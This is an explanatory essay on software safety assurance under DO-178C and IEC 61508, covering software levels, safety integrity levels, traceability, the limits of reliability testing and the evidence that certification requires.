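# Software assurance under DO-178C and IEC 61508, and what it shows about making professional duties auditable

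## Codes of ethics and safety standards: the background

Engineers who write software for aircraft, chemical plants or railway signals work under both codes of ethics and safety standards. Professional bodies issue the codes, which set out what their members owe to employers, colleagues and, above all, the public. Technical committees write the standards, which specify what a developer must produce before software goes into a system that could injure people. DO-178C is the standard for software in civil aircraft, and IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and software-based systems that perform safety functions in industry.

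Codes of ethics and safety standards share an aim but differ in what an outsider can inspect. An engineer's duty to put public safety first is partly a matter of motive and judgement, which regulators and customers cannot inspect directly. DO-178C and IEC 61508 turn a good part of that duty into records they can inspect, such as lists of requirements, test reports, and the signatures of reviewers who did not write the code. Some of the duty cannot be recorded this way, and which parts are left out depends on how the standards work in detail.

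### Oaths and codes

A code of ethics is a professional body's statement of its members' duties, and it applies to them whether or not they have promised aloud to follow it. An oath also states duties, but it binds people through their own spoken promise, as when many new physicians swear versions of the Hippocratic oath.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) jointly approved the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* in the late 1990s. Donald Gotterbarn chaired the task force that drafted it. Its eight principles cover the public, the client and employer, the product, professional judgement, management, the profession, colleagues and the engineer's own learning, and 80 clauses give the details. The drafters addressed the code to anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer, not only to members of the two societies.

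An earlier draft of the software engineering code of ethics began with the product. According to *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in Communications of the ACM, the drafters then put the public first because engineers should consider their obligations in the order the principles are listed, and the obligation to the public is the final arbiter.

Clause 1.03 allows engineers to approve a program only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specifications, passes appropriate tests and does no harm to privacy, quality of life or the environment. Engineers decide what makes a belief well founded or a test appropriate, as the drafters intended. The preamble to the full text says the code is "not a simple ethical algorithm" and recommends reflection on principles rather than "blind reliance on detailed regulations". It says engineers should ask, for instance,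 how a reasonably well-informed public would view a decision and how the decision would affect the people with the least power.

The code also has a short version that lists only the principles. Its preamble raises the opposite worry, that aspirations without details "can become high sounding but empty". The 80 clauses supply only some of the detail, since none of them sets a number of tests or names a record that an engineer must keep. For that, clause 3.06 tells engineers to follow the professional standards that best fit the task and to depart from them only for ethical or technical reasons. The obvious candidates are DO-178C for flight software and IEC 61508 for industrial safety systems.

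### DO-178C

The full title of DO-178C is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American body whose initials once stood for Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, wrote it with EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. EUROCAE publishes the same content as ED-12C.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the history of DO-178. It dates the first edition to 1982, though RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981. Revision A followed in 1985, and Revision B, a complete rewrite, in December 1992. Revision B sorted software into more levels than before, according to the worst effect its misbehavior could have on an aircraft, and added tables listing the objectives for each level.

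A joint committee worked on revision C from March 2005 to November 2011. Its terms of reference required it to stay compatible with revision B unless that would leave the document behind current practice, block new technology or neglect emerging trends. The committee therefore corrected errors, clarified wording and closed some gaps, but kept much of the approach from 1992, which still governs flight software today. It covered newer techniques in separate supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish properties of software. A further document covered the tools that developers use.

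DO-178C covers only airborne software, while companion documents cover airborne electronic hardware and the software in certain ground systems. Its stated purpose is to guide the production of software that performs its intended function, with enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules. It contains no method for working out which failures would endanger an aircraft. Holloway and Graydon found that it depends on a separate safety process for the aircraft and its systems, and on requirements that come to the software team from outside. Following DO-178C faithfully will not correct errors in either. A 2017 FAA circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, treats the standard as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules.

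### IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide organisation of national committees, published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the second in 2010. The consultancy Gofore expects the main parts of a third edition in 2027 (*Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025).

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before its windings overheat. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to detect or respond to anything. The guide's examples of safety-related systems include emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, railway signalling and the load indicator on a crane. They also include fly-by-wire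 flight controls, although in civil aviation the software for these falls under DO-178C.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), to give the standard its full title, has seven parts:

- Part 1 holds the general requirements, from the first analysis of hazards to the scrapping of the equipment.
- Part 2 covers the electronic systems and their hardware.
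- Part 3 covers software.
- Part 4 defines the terms.
- Part 5 gives example methods for choosing a safety integrity level, the standard's grade for how dependable a safety function must be.
- Part 6 gives guidance on applying Parts 2 and 3.
- Part 7 describes techniques and measures.

IEC wrote IEC 61508 for companies to apply directly where their industry has no functional safety standard of its own, and as a basis for other standards. IEC's technical committees must use Parts 1 to 4, wherever they can, when they prepare standards for particular products and sectors. The software company itemis lists the main standards derived from it as IEC 61511 for process plant, IEC 62061 for machinery, EN 50129 and EN 50716 for railways, and ISO 26262 for cars. A sector standard can use the industry's own vocabulary and may require less where the equipment is simpler.

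IEC 61508 also covers more of the system than DO-178C, which addresses only the software. It applies to the whole chain that carries out a safety function, from the sensor through the control logic to the valve or brake, including any critical action by a human operator.

### Random and systematic failure

Most of the requirements in both standards cover how people develop software, rather than the finished machine, because of the way software fails.

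IEC 61508 divides all failures of a safety-related system into random hardware failures and systematic failures. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, reproduces the definitions and warns that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what it means in statistics. Parts corrode, crack or burn out. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but equipment with many parts fails at a fairly steady rate that engineers can measure and plan around.

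A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in a specification, design, program or maintenance procedure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the examples of a valve installed the wrong way round, a gas detector with its protective cover still on after commissioning, and a programming error. In their account, the mistake stays in the system, often unnoticed, until some condition triggers it and the system fails. The system will fail again whenever that condition returns, until someone removes the mistake. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic.

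The usual defences against broken parts do little against software mistakes. A replacement unit with the same program contains the same mistake. A backup channel will fail at the same moment as the first if it runs identical software and meets the same condition. The probability of such failures is also harder to measure, and IEC concedes that for systematic failures it "cannot in general be quantified". Lundteigen and Rausand mention the possible argument that if the triggering conditions arrive at random, the failures do too. In practice this helps only if someone can estimate how often the trigger will occur, and the trigger for an undiscovered mistake is unknown.

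IEC 61508 regulates the development work through requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which its committees based on industrial experience and judgement. A developer who has met all the requirements may claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate. The claim rests on a convention among experts, so a failure rate on a certificate is not a measurement of the finished software. Lundteigen and Rausand report that manufacturers' published failure rates mainly reflect random hardware failures, on the argument that good methods have dealt with the systematic ones, and that users often see higher rates in operation.

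### Verification and validation

A product can fail to meet its requirements, or the requirements themselves can be wrong. Engineers check for the first kind of mistake through verification and the second through validation, in the sense most relevant here.

DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, show why the distinction between validation and verification matters in aviation. Working at Boeing under an FAA contract, they examined eight real scenarios, questioned specialists and sorted the underlying causes into four groups. These were incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements, which validation is meant to catch; incorrect implementation of correct requirements, which verification is meant to catch; poor analysis of the effects of changes; and poor planning.

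A missing requirement is particularly hard to catch, because testers who work from the requirements have no reason to look for it. Holloway and Graydon point out in their analysis of DO-178C that a program can satisfy every software requirement and still fail to do its job if those requirements do not properly reflect the requirements of the wider system. NASA guidance therefore calls for the requirements to be settled before the main planning and building begin, and treats validation as one way to make sure that they express the real need.

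### Traceability

To check any of this, an outsider must be able to find the code that deals with a given hazard. Traceability makes this possible through recorded links from each requirement to its design, code and tests, and back again.

IEC's basic guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The hazard analysis shows that the blade must stop before a hand can reach it. The system must therefore cut the motor's power and apply the brake when the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, so that the blade stops within one second. If a small programmable controller did this, the developer's records might look like this, with invented entries for the design, code and test.

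| Label | Item | Links |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hazard: the operator's hand touches the moving blade during cleaning | R1 |
| R1 | Requirement: at 5 mm of lift, cut the power and brake; the blade stops within 1 second | H1, D1, T1 |
| D1 | Design: the controller reads the cover switch every 20 milliseconds | R1, C1 |
| C1 | Code: the routine that reads the switch and commands the motor and brake | D1, T1 |
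| T1 | Test: lift the cover 5 mm at full blade speed and time the stop | R1, C1 |

An inspector can read the table in either direction. If R1 had no link to a test, nobody would have shown that the guard works. If the program contained a routine with no link back to a requirement, such as one that let a technician bypass the switch, the inspector could ask who wanted it and whether anyone had considered the danger. Programmers can also use the links to find which tests to repeat after a change, such as T1 if they slow the switch reading to save processor time.

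Complete traceability links do not prove that a system is safe. If a fingertip fits through a gap of 4 millimetres, the operator can lose a finger even when every row of the table is in order. The mistake would be in the 5-millimetre figure, and only validation would find it. DO-178C still requires traceability between software requirements and system requirements at level D, its lowest level with any objectives.

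IEC's requirement for the guard also specifies a safety integrity level of 2, on a scale from 1 to 4. Both standards rely on such grades, which are based on the harm a failure could cause, to determine what evidence the developer must produce. People who did not produce the evidence then check it.

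## How possible harm sets the required rigour

Under DO-178C, a safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines the software's grade. Under IEC 61508, an analysis of the hazards of a plant or machine does. Developers do not choose the grade themselves. Engineers start both analyses from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the software, attaching numerical failure rates to each kind of harm. Neither standard requires anyone to measure the finished software against those rates, which would take longer than recorded history for the strictest grades.

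### From failure conditions to software levels

Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, guide the assessment in civil aviation. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, or ARP4754B, covers the development of an aircraft and its systems. Its companion, *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, or ARP4761A, covers the methods of safety assessment. SAE published both revisions in December 2023. The FAA's circular on ARP4754 dates from 2011 and still formally recognises only the previous revision, according to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*.

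Engineers begin with the functions of the aircraft, such as stopping on the runway, and ask what would happen if each one failed. A function can stop working, work wrongly or operate when nobody wants it. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the last two are often more dangerous than the first. For example, thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The aircraft needs more distance to stop if they fail to open on the runway, but it may crash if one opens in flight.

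Each of these outcomes is a failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or on people that failures or errors cause or contribute to. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on the airworthiness rule for systems in large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five categories. The table's last column adds the matching software level from DO-178C.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour | Software level |
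|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
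| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from dividing the risk allowed for a whole fleet among its possible catastrophic failure conditions. Rushby reconstructs it from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a rate of about one in a billion hours. Older aircraft had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among 100 conditions gives the same figure. Rushby notes that many recent aircraft types fly in far larger numbers, but the figure has stayed the same.

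The FAA treats these numbers as aids to engineering judgement. It also forbids any single failure from having a catastrophic result, however improbable, and counts failures with a common cause as one. Mistakes in requirements, design and code need a different approach. In a simple system, engineers can find them through exhaustive tests and inspection. For a complex system, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list all the system's states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The developer may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors. The severity of the possible failure determines how rigorous that work must be. For software, the circular refers developers to DO-178, which assigns the software a level instead of the probability used for the failure condition.

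The required rigour depends on the category chosen, and that choice often rests on assumptions about how people will behave. Applicants who count on the crew to respond to a failure must show that pilots will recognise the warning and have time to act. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to pilots' mistakes. Boeing misjudged such a hazard on the 737 MAX, expecting pilots to react faster than they did.

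### How architecture can lower a level

Software takes the level of the worst failure condition it can cause or contribute to, so designers can sometimes lower the level by changing what the software can do. For the thrust reversers, they might add a separate lock that releases only when the wheels carry the aircraft's weight. The command software could then not open a reverser in flight unless the lock also failed.

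ARP4754 has rules for such cases. DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B* recounts that revision A introduced separate assurance levels for functions and for the items that carry them out, and that revision B kept the principles. Where two independent members must both fail to produce a catastrophic condition, the developer may keep one at level A and reduce the other to level C, or put both at level B. Neither member can drop below the level that its own failure would call for. The developer must also show that the two are independent, because a single error defeats both if, for example, the reverser software and the lock rely on the same mistaken rule for recognising a landing.

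According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), DO-178C describes three architectural strategies: partitioning, dissimilar versions of the same software, and safety monitoring. Partitioning keeps programs on a shared computer from interfering with one another. Without it, a level D maintenance log would have to meet level A because it shared a processor with the flight controls. For dissimilar versions, developers write the same program more than once in different ways, hoping the versions will not share a mistake.

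A safety monitor checks the main software and raises an alarm when that software breaks a safety rule. Other systems then ignore the software's output, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function, which is usually less dangerous. Rushby favours this arrangement because a monitor can be much simpler than the software it checks, and so easier to get right. The monitor's own errors also matter, because a false alarm shuts out software that was working.

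### From tolerable risk to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 covers many industries, so it has no fixed list of failure conditions like the one for aircraft. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how engineers work out the grade instead. They first define the equipment that presents the danger, such as a chemical reactor and its ordinary control system, leaving out any safety systems. Specialists in design, operation and maintenance then identify what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The engineers compare the resulting risk with a limit set by the authorities, the company or society. If the risk is too high, they divide the necessary reduction among safety functions and other measures, such as relief valves and protective walls.

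Each safety function then receives a safety integrity level (SIL). The SIL applies to the whole function, such as "close the feed valve when the pressure passes the limit", not to any one part of it. The failure measure depends on how often the function must act. In low-demand mode, with less than one demand a year on average, it is the probability that the function fails when needed. In high-demand mode, where the function acts more often, and in continuous mode, where it works all the time as part of normal operation, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

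| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider such functions unrealistic to build and operate. Many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4 because few other measures could help reduce the risk. Aviation's probability limit for catastrophic failure conditions is at or beyond the strict end of the SIL 4 range.

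Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises to a dangerous level once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that the company will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years. The vessel ruptures when the pressure rises and the shutdown function fails, so:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

0.0001 per year = 0.2 per year × probability of failure on demand

The function may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. Here too, a second line of defence would lower the grade. If an independent relief valve handled nine out of ten pressure rises, the shutdown function would face only 0.02 demands a year. It could then fail on 5 in 1,000 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

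The result is only as accurate as the estimates. If the pressure actually rises once in 20 years, the calculation without the relief valve also gives SIL 2. A fourfold error in estimating how often the pressure rises therefore changes which techniques the standard recommends to the programmers.

### Why testing cannot confirm the figures

The inputs that trigger a software mistake arrive unpredictably, so a program in use can still have a failure rate. If that rate is constant, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−rate × T). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, testers must run the software for so long that a worse program would have had less than a 1% chance of passing:

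T = −ln(0.01) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours

On one unit this takes about 525,000 years. A thousand units running in parallel would take 525 years, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that 10,000 test specimens would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. They added that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten specimens.

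Reliability growth models were a possible shortcut because they predict how reliable a program's final version will be from its improvement as testers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their target required a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the model, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

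Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most versions agreed on. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but if they don't, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson had already tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

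Even a better result with better programs would not show that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would rate the system several hundred times safer than it was. Dissimilar versions may still be worth having, but nobody can demonstrate how much protection they give at such low failure rates.

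In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence, to the problem. If an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees a program run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of failure in the next 1,000. A more favourable prior belief lowers the chance of failure, but a belief strong enough to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini found that neither good development practice nor mathematical proof could supply enough. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability one can claim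 scientifically are "relatively modest".

Failure-free operation can still demonstrate modest levels of reliability. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives how much is needed to show that a function meets each SIL. At 99% confidence, a low-demand function needs 46 demands for SIL 1 and 46,000 for SIL 4. A continuous function needs 460,000 hours for SIL 1, which would take one unit 52 years, and 460 million hours for SIL 4.

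The shutdown function in the example would need to handle about 9,200 demands without a failure. The plant would take 46,000 years to produce that many, but a test rig that simulated one pressure rise a minute could run them in a week. The simulated events would have to match, in kind and proportion, those the plant would produce. The nuclear industry tests protection software this way, typically to support a claim that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000. IEC 61508 does not require such a test, and Ladkin points out that its numerical targets apply to safety functions, not to software. DO-178C mentions software reliability models only among its alternative methods.

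### Operating history and prior confidence

Software already in service may have run for far longer than any test. Ladkin describes a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. That is more than twice the 46 million hours needed for 99% confidence.

The figures are valid only if the logs recorded every failure and the future inputs follow the same distribution as the past ones. Ladkin gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail in a way that its history gave no reason to expect. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working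 properly.

The simple statistics also require that the chance of failure does not depend on what the program has done before. A protection function that returns to the same starting state after every use can meet this condition. An operating system that runs for months accumulates a history, and its exact sequence of inputs will probably never recur. Ladkin considers it close to infeasible to establish an operating system's reliability from its operating history, although IEC's guidance in Part 7 of the standard describes the approach as particularly suitable for operating systems. The first aircraft or plant to use a program also has no operating history to draw on, and a new version strictly needs a new history.

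Other researchers have tried to give the developer's careful work a place in the calculation. Rushby sets out the idea of a probability of perfection, where perfect software is software that will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on tests to show how likely it is to fail. If they accepted that good development reduced the chance of imperfection to one in ten, developers could show the same overall reliability with about a tenth of the testing. Aviation authorities in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low chance of imperfection, which for level A would have to be about one in a billion.

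Rushby doubts that DO-178 achieves this. In 2011 he estimated from in-service incidents that recent flight software might fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also supposed that extensive testing of whole aircraft systems keeps the second factor below one in 1,000. On those figures, the chance of imperfection at level A would be about one in 10,000. These estimates are rough. The method explains why careful development should reduce failures, but a more basic limit is that nobody can check the probability of imperfection by experiment, so it remains a judgement.

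### Whether a SIL means anything for software

A higher software level or SIL requires the developer to produce more evidence and undergo stricter checks. A customer can learn from the grade that this was done, but not how often the software will fail. People still read the figures as measurements. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), for example, cites the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ as proof that engineers can verify numerical safety thresholds in highly complex systems. Engineers can calculate such figures for combinations of hardware failures from data on the parts, but for the software in the same system they show only that the developer met the requirements of its level.

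IEC 61508 partly reflects the difference. It grades software by systematic capability, from 1 to 4, which is a measure of confidence that the developers have avoided design faults well enough for a given SIL. Lundteigen defends having a grade alongside the failure probability because the probability leaves out some types of failure and gives engineers little idea of how to design hardware or write software. The SIL, by contrast, sets how much effort they must make.

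Critics object to linking the rigour of development to a numerical failure rate. Neighbouring SILs differ by a factor of ten in their permitted failure rates, but no measurement shows that the techniques for SIL 3 produce software ten times as dependable as those for SIL 2. Rushby calls the same problem in DO-178 a conundrum, because developers of higher-level software provide more evidence that it is correct, and the authorities accept this as support for a lower rate of failure. Ladkin (2005) argues that claims of extremely low failure rates are impossible to demonstrate and that it is best "simply to give them up". The grades are still useful because engineers have good reason to expect fewer mistakes from more careful work, and so to demand more of it where a failure could kill more people, though they have much less reason to attach a particular failure rate to the result.

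In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that quantifying software reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that engineers can do so in at least one meaningful case. Because they cannot do so in every case, the standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who does only what the standards require may therefore never run a feasible test that would have revealed a way to reduce the risk.

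## DO-178C: objectives and the evidence for them

Once the safety assessment has set a piece of software's level, DO-178C specifies what the developer must show. The standard has three layers. Objectives are the results the developer must achieve, such as accurate and consistent software requirements. Activities are ways of achieving them, such as having a second engineer review the requirements with a checklist. Life cycle data are the records that show the objectives were met, in this case the completed checklist and a list of the faults the reviewer found.

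The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its counterpart to the FAA circular, that developers should meet every objective for their software's level and produce all the associated data. Developers have more freedom over the activities. Holloway and Graydon cite a clause that lets developers replace the standard's activities with others if the authority approves, and conclude that the activities are only suggestions. Once the authority has accepted a plan, however, the developer must carry out every activity in it.

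*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that used this freedom. The company had long developed its flight control software in one pass from requirements to tests, with about one release a year. It then switched to Scrum, in which a team completes small pieces of software in cycles of a few weeks, and still met the level A objectives. Umer reports 76% less effort per requirement and less than half the defect density. The comparison covers only two projects at one company, so these improvements could be due to differences in the people or the task rather than to Scrum.

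### What each level adds

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 2 | Software requirements that reflect the system's requirements, and a tested program that meets them; basic planning, version control and quality assurance |
| C | 62 | 5 | A detailed design and source code, each checked against the stage before; written standards for the work; tests that run every statement |
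| B | 69 | 18 | Checks that requirements, design and code are verifiable and suit the computer they will run on; tests that exercise both outcomes of every decision |
| A | 71 | 30 | MC/DC, the strictest measure of structural coverage; a check for machine code that does not correspond to the source code |

Independence means that someone other than the author does the checking. Umer gives the same totals as *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, but sources disagree about how many objectives require independence. The table has the figures usually quoted, while Rapita's are three higher at every level, at 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D. Rapita may have counted the three objectives for certification liaison, the process of dealing with the authority, which apply at every level. Both sets of figures rise by 13 between levels C and B, and Holloway and Graydon's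 breakdown of the standard confirms that increase.

The largest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D the developer has to show only that the program does what its requirements specify, and EASA does not count the source code as part of the approved design. From level C up, the developer also has to account for the design and the code. Level A has only two more objectives than level B. The main difference is that 12 more objectives need independence, so people can check less of their own work.

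### From a system requirement to a tested program

Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, developed level B software that steers a drone away from other aircraft, basing its functions on an earlier NASA project. The table follows one requirement of such a system through the documents that DO-178C calls for. The design and test details are invented.

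| Stage | Example | Document |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The drone avoids aircraft on a collision course | System requirements, which come from outside DO-178C |
| High-level requirement | When the software identifies a threat, it commands an avoidance manoeuvre | Software Requirements Data |
| Architecture and low-level requirements | The manoeuvre module compares the two altitudes and selects a climb if the drone is higher | Design Description |
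| Source code | The function that makes the comparison | Source Code |
| Object code | The compiled program, ready to load into the drone's computer | Executable Object Code |
| Test | A simulated aircraft approaches from slightly below; the software should command a climb within one second | Software Verification Cases and Procedures |
| Test result | The software commanded a climb after 0.4 seconds | Software Verification Results |
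| Links between all of these | The high-level requirement leads to the module, the function and the test, and back | Trace Data |

High-level requirements describe how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system, as George Romanski, head of the verification company Verocel, explained to Wong in *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. They need not reflect how the program works inside. Low-level requirements describe those internal workings in enough detail for a programmer to write the code from them.

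At levels A to C, engineers check the high-level requirements against the system requirements, the low-level requirements against the high-level ones, and the source code against the low-level ones. They then test whether the compiled program satisfies both the high-level and the low-level requirements. A design review, a code review or a test could therefore reveal a mistake in the altitude comparison. Some tests must run on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a program that works on a developer's desktop may behave differently there.

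### Why derived requirements go back to the safety assessors

Zrelli and colleagues found a serious gap in the high-level requirements before writing any code. They expressed the requirements in a formal language and used Alloy, a tool that searches for cases in which a stated rule fails. Alloy found a case in which the software identified a threat but commanded no manoeuvre. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre should begin, and another did not specify which of several threats to deal with first. The conditions for changing or ending a manoeuvre were also too vague.

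The team rewrote both requirements and added two derived requirements, with a written reason for them. Alloy then found no more failures. It searches only cases up to a chosen size, which in this study was five objects of each kind, so it reported only that the rule "may be valid".

A derived requirement is one that the software developers add themselves and that does not come directly from a higher-level requirement. Developers need derived requirements because system requirements leave many details open, but these additions can introduce a danger unknown to the safety assessors. Suppose the developers decide that when two aircraft approach, the drone should respond only to the nearer one. The drone could then turn away from the nearer aircraft and into the path of the other.

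The safety assessors approved a system that avoids collisions but have not yet approved this particular rule, and they have the whole-aircraft analysis needed to judge it. DO-178C therefore requires developers to give them the derived high-level requirements at levels A to D and the derived low-level requirements at levels A to C. If the assessors find a new hazard, they can have the requirement changed, call for another safeguard or raise the software level.

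A reviewer who had not drafted the drone's 16 high-level requirements then checked them against the standard's objectives. On the completed form, the reviewer marked the requirements as accurate and verifiable, but noted that some had not been until the team corrected them. The reviewer also marked the algorithms as accurate, but noted that there were none. An outsider who read only the answers would miss these details. To judge the review, an auditor would need the separate defect records as well as the form.

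### Plans, records and the closing summary

The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC) is the developer's opening proposal to the authority. It describes the software, its level and how the developer intends to meet the objectives. Four more plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes this stage as a negotiation over how the developer will do the work, because the standard has already fixed the goals. Agreement at the start protects the developer from spending years on an approach that the authority would refuse, and gives the authority specific promises to check later.

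Configuration management keeps track of versions. Its six objectives apply at every level from D to A, though how they apply to particular documents varies. Holloway and Graydon explain that without them, a test report might not identify the version tested, so nobody could tell whether it applied to the program on the aircraft. A developer might also keep the source code but not the compiler, and a later attempt to rebuild the program might then produce different machine code. Controls on loading ensure that only authorised versions reach the aircraft.

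Engineers write problem reports when the software misbehaves, when someone departs from a plan or when a document contains an error. Under EASA's guidance, a company that wants to reuse older approved software in a new aircraft must first plan how to resolve any problems still open in these reports that could affect safety there. It must also correct known weaknesses in its development process if they left any objective unmet.

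Quality assurance auditors check whether people followed the plans. They might discover that a tester skipped half the tests, whereas finding out that the drone turns the wrong way is the tester's job. The auditors must be independent of the developers. All this takes many people. The company in Umer's study typically had five to ten programmers and 22 to 40 other specialists, who worked on system engineering, simulation, testing, configuration management, quality assurance and certification.

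At the end, the developer writes the Software Accomplishment Summary (SAS), which compares the finished work with the PSAC, explains any departures from the plan and lists the problems still open. The developer must submit at least the PSAC, the SAS and an index of the exact versions that make up the software. The developer can keep the rest of the evidence, but EASA may ask to see any of it.

### The reasoning behind the objectives

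None of this explains why meeting the objectives should make software safe. Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the explanation by rewriting DO-178C as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Each argument has a conclusion, the premises that support it and a warrant, the reason those premises are enough. They kept to the standard's wording wherever they could, and did not guess at reasons missing from both DO-178C and its supporting document. FAA specialists commented on drafts, and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts that the result was faithful to the standard.

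At level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two main premises are that the high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements and that the program satisfies the high-level requirements. A separate "confidence argument" covers planning, configuration management, quality assurance and similar work, which gives people reason to trust the evidence. Levels A and B differ only in this confidence argument, so a level A developer makes the same main claims about the software as a level B developer but has to give stronger grounds for believing them.

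The argument draws a conclusion about safety from two premises about correctness. Correctness can stand in for safety only because DO-178C relies on the separate safety process to supply sound requirements, and the people running that process have to know which requirements the developers have added. Holloway and Graydon think DO-178C obscures this dependence enough that some of its critics seem unaware of it. They also question whether safety assessment and software development can remain separate as software takes over more of an aircraft's functions.

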